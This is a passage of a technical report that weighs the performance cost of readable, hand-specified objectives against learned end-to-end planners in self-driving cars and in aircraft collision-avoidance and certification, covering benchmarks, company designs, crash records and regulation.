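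Nine of the 16 scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed to minimise a written cost for factors such as comfort, speed and closeness to other cars. Look had tuned the planner's weights on a different benchmark and did not adjust them for this one. When a car stood in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenes and the textbook planner in 13. The textbook planner did no better against cars that steered towards its own car, because UniAD's forecasts missed the turn and the planner applied the written cost to those incorrect forecasts.

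A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, has since overtaken UniAD, scoring 44.9 on the same 436 scenes, 3.1 points more than the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so the gap may come as much from perception as from planning. HUGSIM also helps the textbook planner by not penalising driving in the oncoming lane. The same planner scored only 81.6 on Val14 in nuPlan, which does penalise this.

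End-to-end models are still improving with scale. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network drove steadily better as it practiced more against copies of itself, and after about 10 million steps it overtook one that only imitated people. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports the best result at the time on Bench2Drive, a CARLA-based test, using only cameras. But as Look points out, researchers mostly compare such models with each other, so their results seldom show how large the penalty is for readable planners.

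### The penalty on each test

For each comparison, the table shows the best planner with a readable objective and the best learned planner, excluding hybrids. Penalties are in whole points.

| Test | Readable objective | Learned rival | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, non-reactive | PDM-Closed, 92.8 | CaRL (tuned), 93.9 | +1 |
| Val14, reactive | PDM-Closed, 92.1 | GIGAFLOW, 93.8 | +2 |
| nuPlan-R, random set | PDM-Closed, 90.6 | Diffusion Planner, 88.5 | −2 |
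| nuPlan-R, hard set | PDM-Closed, 67.3 | Diffusion Planner, 75.7 | +8 |
| Hard set, IDM traffic | RAD, 80.5 | LAD, 70.8 | −10 |
| Hard set, recorded traffic | Look's nuPlan planner, 75.3 | Diffusion Planner, 76.0 | +1 |
| InterPlan | RAD, 72 | LAD, 40 | −32 |
| CARLA | PDM-Lite, 73 | CaRL, 64 | −9 |
| HUGSIM, same perception | Best textbook planner, 41.8 | UniAD, 32.0 | −10 |
| HUGSIM, any perception | Best textbook planner, 41.8 | WA-JEPA, 44.9 | +3 |

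The large negative figures come from comparisons that leave out the strongest learned planners or, in CARLA, give the readable planner extra information. The +8 comes from scenes chosen because PDM-Closed fails in them. In fairer comparisons between strong planners of both kinds, the penalty was small, between about −2 and +3 points, but the learned planners have been improving faster.

A point on these tests has no fixed value in money. On nuPlan, a planner loses one point if it crashes in one more scene out of a hundred, or if its progress mark is 3.2% lower in every scene. An operator would pay very different amounts to avoid these two losses. In non-reactive traffic, the tuned version of CaRL beats PDM-Closed mainly on progress (96.1 against 92.1). PDM-Closed is slightly better on collisions (98.1 against 97.2), a difference equivalent to about ten of the 1,118 scenes. In the break-even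 condition, slower progress reduces what the work is worth to buyers, and collisions add to accident costs. An operator who had to pay in full for every crash might therefore prefer PDM-Closed, even though its score is a point lower.

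## What did driving companies keep and what did they drop?

In the fairest simulator tests, planners with a written score came within about three points of the best learned planners, but companies with cars on the road have largely stopped using written scores to choose a path. Several kept a readable record of what the car has detected, or a separate check that can reject a plan.

### Why Tesla removed its written rules

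Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used to contain thousands of lines of hand-written code. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports that version 12, released in 2024, replaced everything between the cameras and the car's controls with a single neural network. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said his team had liked explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but dropped them because "codifying human values was really difficult".

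Somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay a cyclist's comfort is worth, and then make similar decisions about splashing pedestrians, blocking driveways and hesitating at junctions. A network can instead learn these trade-offs from recordings of good drivers. Elluswamy explained Tesla's decision but gave no measurements of how much better the car drove.

Tesla may also have saved on engineering. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, says end-to-end training lets a company employ fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to connect modules. He thinks this approach takes much less work to get the first 90% of the driving right, but is dangerous. Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at AI Sweden, says in the same article that finding where such a system went wrong "becomes just short of impossible".

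### What Waymo kept

Waymo started with many small models, such as one that detected pedestrians and one that recognised green lights. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says it moved to fewer, larger models so that data, rather than engineers' assumptions, would determine what matters.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the current design. One part of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and picks out objects. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this part can prompt the car to take a different route. A third part, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's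 own path. Waymo trains all three parts together.

The model's parts communicate mainly through learned numbers that nobody can read, but the model also produces a readable list of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. The learned numbers avoid most of the information loss at the interface because they give the decoder more than a box and a label. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver. The drawback is the same as in a concept bottleneck model with a side channel, because an engineer can check the list to see whether the car detected a cyclist but can't learn from it why the car passed so close.

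An onboard validation layer then checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer may therefore have readable limits but use a learned model to judge whether a path breaks them.

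The layer may also be less independent than it sounds. According to Waymo, the world decoder generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the model misses a pedestrian, those signals could omit the pedestrian too.

Waymo also has a learned critic outside the car that reviews driving logs and simulations, flags bad driving and supplies feedback for training. It doesn't score the car's options on the road, so it is not a run-time critic of the type described earlier. Waymo builds the critic on the same underlying model as the driver, which again raises the possibility that the two share blind spots.

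By this report's definitions, a Waymo car is an end-to-end trained system with a validation layer, since the layer's limits can only veto paths.

### Nvidia, Mobileye and Wayve

Nvidia supplies the driver-assistance software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA and describes it as a combination of classical perception and end-to-end AI models. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the end-to-end model drives when a safety evaluator's confidence in it is high enough, and that a conventional system takes over otherwise. A readable planner could therefore choose the car's actions, but only when confidence in the end-to-end model is too low. Nvidia markets the system as "Level 2++", which means a human still has to watch the road and remains responsible.

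Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, has published formulas that anyone can check by hand. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its minimum gap behind another car is

$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $u$ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at $B$, while the car behind accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at $b$. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

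Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with invented settings of $\rho = 0.5$ seconds and $a = 2$, $b = 4$ and $B = 8$ metres per second squared. The gap has to be at least 40 metres. If an engineer raises the response time $\rho$ to one second, the minimum gap becomes 56 metres. This change lowers performance, since about a quarter fewer cars per hour would fit through a lane at that spacing.

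RSS rules out dangerous actions and leaves the choice among safe ones to a separate planner, which can be learned. People can read RSS's rules, but like PDM-Closed's score, the rules work only if the perception system works.

Wayve, a British company, trains one network for the whole driving task, but Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in a Wayve diagram. Wayve has also written about improving the "latent representations" of an emergency reflex. These are a network's internal numbers, so this part may make the car safer without making it easier to inspect.

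Bosch, the German car-parts maker, keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, but lets joint training adapt the interfaces between them, which can change what the signals there mean. Yoshida reports that Bosch's technology chief had no clear answer when asked at a conference in Vienna how interpretable those signals were.

| Design | What normally chooses the path | Readable part | What that part can do |
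|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD | One network | No separate objective | – |
| Waymo | Jointly trained model | Object and road lists, limits | Help to reject a path |
| Nvidia and Mercedes | End-to-end model | Conventional system | Take over some situations |
| Mobileye's RSS | A separate planner | Distance formulas | Rule out actions |
| Wayve | One network | No readable objective | – |

None of these designs routinely uses a readable objective to choose the path. The penalty for doing so is small in simulators, so the companies probably avoid it because the objective takes work to write and maintain and because information is lost between perception and planning, a loss that most of those simulators leave out.

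### What the extra parts cost

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* estimates that a Waymo car's hardware costs about ten times as much as a comparable Tesla's. Inspectability probably accounts for little of that difference, because Waymo's lidar and radar help the car detect its surroundings whether or not anyone can read the result. A camera-only car could have a validation layer too. A reader's comment under Understanding AI's article gives the example of comma.ai, whose add-on driver-assistance system uses a camera-based network trained end to end and a separate safety processor that checks what passes between the network and the car.

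How much extra hardware a company can afford depends on how far the car drives. Suppose the hardware costs $50,000 and lasts five years. That comes to 20 cents a mile in a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year, and 83 cents a mile in a private car that drives 12,000. (These figures are invented.) Tesla sells most of its cars to private buyers, so it has more reason than Waymo to leave equipment out.

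A validation layer also takes time, because it can check a path only after the model has proposed it. If the check took 10 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 14 centimetres. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the actual delay or any other performance penalty from the layer. Waymo reports that vision-language models such as Gemini are too slow for real-time control, so it runs a faster component alongside.

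The main staffing cost is the labelling and interface code that Koopman says end-to-end companies can do without. Waymo automates much of the labelling. The readable lists let Waymo simulate traffic cheaply on a very large scale, and let engineers test the perception part separately by comparing its output with what was really in the scene. The lists save money in testing even if no customer or regulator asks to see them, which probably explains why Waymo kept them when Tesla dropped its written rules.

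### Waymo's argument against pure end-to-end systems

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that a purely end-to-end design doesn't meet the company's safety standard for a service as large as Waymo's (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He said that even the best models hallucinate and that a car doesn't get a second attempt. Dolgov has called a single-network design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

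If this is right, readable parts improve performance at the level of safety that driverless service needs. But Waymo published its ten lessons without test results comparing the two designs. The EMMA paper did report weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements, but only for one research model in 2024.

Waymo also has a commercial reason to make the argument. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data, and would be harder for newer rivals to meet.

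Understanding AI replies that the designs differ less than either side admits. Without its sensor-fusion part, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's, and Waymo could remove that part if it stopped being useful. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, has said that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a system, not how many parts it has, and that there is no consensus yet on whether a single-part system is best. Investors may also have encouraged Wayve and Tesla to play down any modules they have, since a radically new approach is easier to sell.

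The reply is convincing about the driving models, but it doesn't address the onboard validation layer. That layer matters more here because it is the part of Waymo's car that comes closest to using written rules.

### The road records

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. Waymo compares the cars' crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

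| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires, and other researchers can repeat the calculations. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

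Tesla's record is much shorter. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, only 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, puts the driverless total at nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on December 2, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that included supervised driving. Lambert (2026) found in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla each week in October.

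Tesla's AI chief said that the company's first 380,000 driverless miles had brought "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" covers every injury, this is weak evidence of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 per 380,000 miles. If crashes are independent, an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of driving that far without one. Over two million miles, the same driver would average six or seven injury crashes and a Waymo car in Austin about one, so a full count of Tesla's driverless injury crashes would now be informative.

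The closest figure to an overall crash rate for Tesla comes from the news aggregator Particle News, whose article *teslas fsd supervised fleet tops 10 billion miles hitting musks data target* gives 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or 17.5 per million miles. This can't be compared with Waymo's injury rate of 0.67, because companies have to report even minor contact. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, the collision changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Most of Tesla's robotaxi miles at the time also had a monitor on board.

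The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and that both crashes with reported injuries were in faster tests with a driver. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, however, the blogger Motorhead (2026) calculates from federal reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its miles.

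### Why the records cannot settle the question of design

Tesla's cars have only cameras, while Waymo's also have lidar, radar and detailed maps. If Tesla published a rate calculated exactly like Waymo's and it was five times as high, any of these differences could explain the gap, regardless of how each car's software chooses its path.

The cars also drive in different places. Tesla has often limited its service to outlying areas, while Waymo's largest totals come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The estimated injury-crash rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so location alone can more than triple the expected number of crashes. Waymo adjusts for location when it compares its cars with human drivers, but that doesn't make its crash rate comparable with Tesla's.

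Human staff also complicate the comparison, because safety monitors prevent some crashes and remote operators can cause others. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla classed one crash as a remote-operator collision, and that crash is weak evidence about Tesla's network. Waymo's cars can also get help from remote staff.

Even comparing Waymo with its own past is difficult. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the company's software and vehicles change constantly, so the present car may differ from the one that drove many of the miles behind its safety data (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Koopman goes further, calling a Waymo with end-to-end software "a completely different vehicle" to which the earlier safety data do not apply.

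A better test would simulate the same car, sensors and routes with and without the validation layer. The difference in crashes would measure the layer's effect on safety, and the number of safe paths it rejected would measure its performance penalty.

### What vehicle approval rules ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and need no federal approval before selling them. The standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can challenge a certification afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and put it into commercial service on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the technical data behind the certification,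 including how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reports that the agency then ordered Tesla to prove compliance under oath, with $139 million at stake. The published summary of the audit does not mention the software's objective.

NHTSA can also investigate how a car drives. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant it. If a planner used a written score, investigators could look up whether it has a term for school-zone limits and how much weight that term carries, but they have to watch a single network drive to see how it behaves. The procedure gives manufacturers no credit for making a planner that can be inspected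 this way.

Most other large car markets use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle type before sale. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system has to avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, provided the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The rule itself is as readable as any cost function, but an authority can test a car against it without knowing whether a formula or a network applies the brakes. The manufacturer also has to document its safety measures for an audit.

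The UN has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working party approved in January 2026. It relies on an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Readable parts can make a safety case easier to write, because engineers can present separate evidence that the car detects pedestrians and that it brakes for them. A company with a single network can instead support its case with results from simulations and road driving. In the break-even condition, the regulation gives readable designs a saving on compliance, probably a modest one, but still allows their rivals to compete.

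Tesla's progress in Europe fits this. 苏 reports that nine EU countries now allow the supervised version of FSD, which has more than 100,000 users there. Supervised systems face lighter requirements than driverless ones because a human remains responsible, so this doesn't show that a driverless Tesla would meet the stricter ones.

Waymo's readable parts did not protect it from regulators either. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard", Sataua reports. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already changed its software after similar incidents in May. To return to the freeways, it has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A car with a single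 network could meet that condition in the same way.

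## How did certification keep verifiable designs in aircraft?

Tesla could certify the Cybercab for American roads itself, but an airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has accepted the evidence that its software is safe. For decades, the kind of evidence used has been easy to produce for hand-written code but almost impossible to produce for a neural network.

### How software wins approval

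The evidence follows a standard called DO-178C. An international committee wrote it, and both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. Engineers first work out how bad a failure could be, on a scale described in Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017). It runs from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much a developer has to prove. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers to satisfy every objective for their level. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, level A had 66 objectives under the previous version, DO-178B.

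Many of the objectives concern tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code, and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. The purpose, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, is an "absence of unintended function", meaning that the software should do what its requirements specify and nothing else.

Developers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C the tests have to run every statement, and at level B they also have to take every branch. At level A they have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds when an aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to meet the level A requirement.

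| Low | Gear up | Flaps up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | On |

The first two tests differ only in height, the first and third only in the gear, and the last two only in the flaps.

AdaCore explains that a developer can also put software of different levels on the same aircraft by showing that the parts cannot interfere with each other. This keeps costs down because the developer doesn't have to test the entertainment system as thoroughly as the flight controls.

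### What the paperwork costs

Published cost figures are rough estimates, largely from people who sell compliance tools or advice. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* quotes Vance Hilderman, then an executive at a supplier of embedded software, as saying that new suppliers believed the standard added 50–100% to development costs, while experienced ones put it at 20%. Hilderman's *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) gives 20–40% for DO-178B and adds that DO-178C can cost more. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives 25–40%, citing another source. None of these sources gives a separate figure for level A, which probably costs more than these averages because it requires more testing than the lower levels.

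Even a high certification cost might not matter much, because developers pay it once per product. If certification added 40% to a hypothetical €50 million software project, the extra €20 million would come to €10,000 per aircraft over 2,000 aircraft, a small amount for an airliner that costs tens of millions.

### Slower code and unused processor cores

Certification can also make software run more slowly. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into machine instructions, and an optimizing compiler rearranges those instructions to run faster. The optimized instructions may no longer look much like the source code, which makes it harder to check them against it. *Towards Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in Flight Control Software* explains that developers of the most critical flight software have turned optimization off so that the structure of the machine code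 matches the source.

The performance loss shows up in the worst-case execution time, the longest a program could take. Flight control software has to finish each calculation within a fixed time slot. In an invented example, if the slot is 10 milliseconds and the worst case is 9, 1 millisecond is left for new functions. An optimizer that cut the worst case by a fifth would leave 2.8 milliseconds.

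CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, can recover some of this lost performance. Its developers wrote a computer-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated it with Airbus on level A software, comparing its worst-case times and code size with those of the existing compiler. With the proof as evidence, the machine code no longer has to resemble the source, so engineers can turn optimization back on. CompCert optimizes only moderately, so some of the penalty remains. But part of the penalty came from the method of checking, and a better method can reduce it without making the software less verifiable.

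Processors with several cores were a harder problem. Two programs on separate cores often share memory, and one may have to wait while the other uses it. A program that always finishes in 8 milliseconds when it runs alone might take 14 when another program is using the memory. EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) warns that such interference could make critical software behave unpredictably or stop it from finishing in time. A developer can avoid this by using only one core, but on a four-core chip that gives up as much as three-quarters of the computing capacity.

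Personal computers with two cores went on sale in 2005. Aviation authorities set out a common position in CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), but it had no official force. AFuzion's *CAST-32A and AC 20-193 for Avionics Multi-Core Processing* reports that the authorities at first had no settled way to give multi-core designs credit towards certification. EASA issued its guidance in 2022, and the FAA followed in January 2024 with *Use of Multi-Core Processors*. The penalty, expressed as a capability lag, was well over a decade.

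### ACAS X: a collision-avoidance system with an explicit objective

None of this requires software to have an objective that anyone can read. ACAS X is the best example in aviation of a system that has one. It warns pilots when they are about to fly too close to another aircraft and tells them whether to climb, descend or level off.

Its predecessor, TCAS, uses rules. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it works out whether climbing or descending would give more separation, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. Engineers then added many exceptions for sensor errors and for pilots who do something else. Anyone with the specification can read these rules, but Kochenderfer (2010) found that the justification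 for some of them had been lost, so reading the rules evidently doesn't always reveal the objective behind them. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last revision took nearly six years, although it made only a few changes.

For ACAS X, engineers wrote down the objective instead. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe large costs for near mid-air collisions and small ones for alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. A statistical model predicts how both aircraft might move. A computer then finds the cheapest action in every situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

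$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the expected cost from situation $s$ at time $t$ if the system acts as well as possible from then on, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$, and $P$ is the chance that $a$ leads to situation $s'$.

Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near-collision and 100 to an alert, both invented numbers. At the last moment when an alert can help, the chance of a near-collision is 5% without one and 1% with one. The expected penalty is 500 for staying silent and 100 + 100 = 200 for alerting, so the system alerts. One step earlier, there is an even chance that the other aircraft will drift clear by itself, so the expected penalty for waiting is half of 200, or 100. Alerting at this step would cut the risk to 0.2%, for a total of 100 + 20 = 120, so the system waits. If the engineers lower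 the penalty for an alert to 50, the expected penalty at this step is 75 for waiting and 70 for alerting, so the system alerts immediately.

The real system also waits sometimes when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. By working backwards, the computer takes about ten minutes to cover more possible flight paths than there are particles in the universe. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes in 2012. On board, the system looks up the expected penalty for each action every second and picks the action with the lowest. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, the penalty is 0.8 for staying silent and 0.1 for telling the pilot to level off.

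ACAS X doesn't quite fit the definition of an inspectable-objective design, because engineers can't change its behaviour on board just by changing a cost. They have to recompute the table first. But they compute it from the written costs and a model of the traffic rather than by training on examples, so there is no gap between a training objective and what a network has learned. People can read those costs even though the 300-megabyte table is too long to read line by line.

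### How it compared with the old rules

Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of tuning, in which experts went through nine rounds of examining simulated encounters, noting what they disliked and changing the costs. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, which disrupts air traffic. The experts raised the cost of alerts and added a term for the difference between the advised rate of climb and the current one, and many of those instructions became gentler. They had seen the effect of leaving something out of the objective and then added it, as in the example of the frightened cyclist.

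For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen without any system, the simulations had 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. ACAS X also gave 50% fewer alerts than TCAS in the detailed results (the paper's abstract gives 59%) and 28% fewer disruptive alerts. By the developers' own measurements, ACAS X performed better than TCAS, so it carried no performance penalty relative to it. The developers did not test ACAS X against a system trained end to end.

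An earlier version did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. It issued 38% more advisories because Kochenderfer and colleagues had not included such approaches in the traffic model. The cost function was reasonable, but the system mistook planned approaches for threats. The developers added a separate table for those runways.

ACAS X had a readable objective and better results than TCAS, but it was not approved quickly. The FAA began formal research on it in 2009. Europe has allowed it on large airliners only since March 10, 2025, under rules that let operators fit either ACAS X or the latest TCAS, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. Development took part of that time, since the team was still tuning the logic for a flight test in August 2013. But formal work on a standard was due to start that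 October, more than eleven years before Europe allowed the system.

### A network that copies the table

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needs a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers proposed replacing the table with neural networks that imitate it. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (2022) puts the networks at less than 3 megabytes, about 700 times smaller. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each network has roughly 13,000 weights, few enough for researchers to prove properties of it, and the networks became a standard test for methods of verifying neural networks.

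Most of that work checks single answers, for example that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole flight. They worked backwards from collisions and found that the system's own advice could lead to one from a safe position, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obey instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Each wrong answer mattered because it affected the next situation. The networks they tested were an early prototype.

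One fix keeps the networks and part of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes dividing all inputs into boxes. A verification tool then checks whether the network's possible advice in each box agrees with the table's. Where the check fails, the aircraft stores the table's entry and uses it instead of the network's advice. In an earlier study of horizontal manoeuvres, the stored entries took up less memory than the network, so most of the memory saving remained.

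The repair works because the table gives the right answer for every input. An end-to-end driving network has no such reference, so nobody could build this kind of safety net for it.

### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Run-time assurance lets engineers leave a complex controller in charge without a complete table of right answers. They add a simple monitor, which they can verify fully, and a simple backup. If the aircraft is about to leave the region from which the backup can still recover, the monitor hands control to the backup.

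Suppose the danger is hitting the ground. An aircraft descending at speed $v$, with a response time $t$ and an upward acceleration $a$ during recovery, needs a height of at least

$$h = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second, with $t$ = 0.5 seconds and $a$ = 10 metres per second squared, the formula gives 30 metres. The monitor needs only the height, the speed and this formula, even if the controller has a billion weights. It resembles the validation layers in some self-driving cars, but when it rejects a manoeuvre, it has a verified one to use instead.

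The monitor adds its own performance penalty whenever it interrupts a flight that would have been safe, which happens more often under cautious settings. Like a validation layer, it can only block actions, so a controller that wasted fuel or took strange routes at a safe height would never trigger it.

### Where the authorities stand on learned components

The usual certification evidence doesn't work for neural networks, for two reasons. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't trace requirements to individual weights. Coverage tests also become meaningless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

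EASA will therefore initially exclude learned components from levels A and B, and elsewhere accept only those that developers train in advance on labelled examples. The first release of ED-324, a draft international standard, also covers only levels C and D. The FAA has proceeded case by case. It agreed with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, on how to approve a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and its function is at level D. Pilots decide whether to follow its suggestions.

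A run-time monitor does not yet make a network easier to certify. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not reduce the required level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system, and the FAA did not reduce it for the Collins network either. EASA is following research on run-time monitors as possible evidence.

The restrictions are already loosening. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that September that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it has not required a readable objective.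 Developers have to explain a network's outputs to an appropriate degree, either by choosing a more interpretable design or by other means, such as heatmaps that show which parts of an image affected the output.

### What the process missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

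MCAS was simple, hand-written code that did what its requirements specified, so a reviewer who traced every line would have found no unintended function. The faults were in the requirements and the safety assessment. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without fully revisiting the consequences.

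After the crashes, the readable rule helped investigators establish why the aircraft had dived and helped Boeing change the software to compare two sensors and act only once per event. But readability did not prevent the crashes, because the people who read the requirements shared the assumptions of those who wrote them.

### Why the industry could bear the penalty

No airline could buy a cheaper, faster flight computer that had skipped certification. Every maker had to meet the same standard, so extra testing, unoptimized code and idle cores raised everyone's costs without giving anyone an advantage. This is the barred-rival case of the break-even condition, in which a product has to be worth buying but doesn't have to beat every design that engineers could build.

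Makers could also cheaply replace the performance they gave up, because a faster processor to run slow code or more memory to hold a large table adds little to the price of an airliner.

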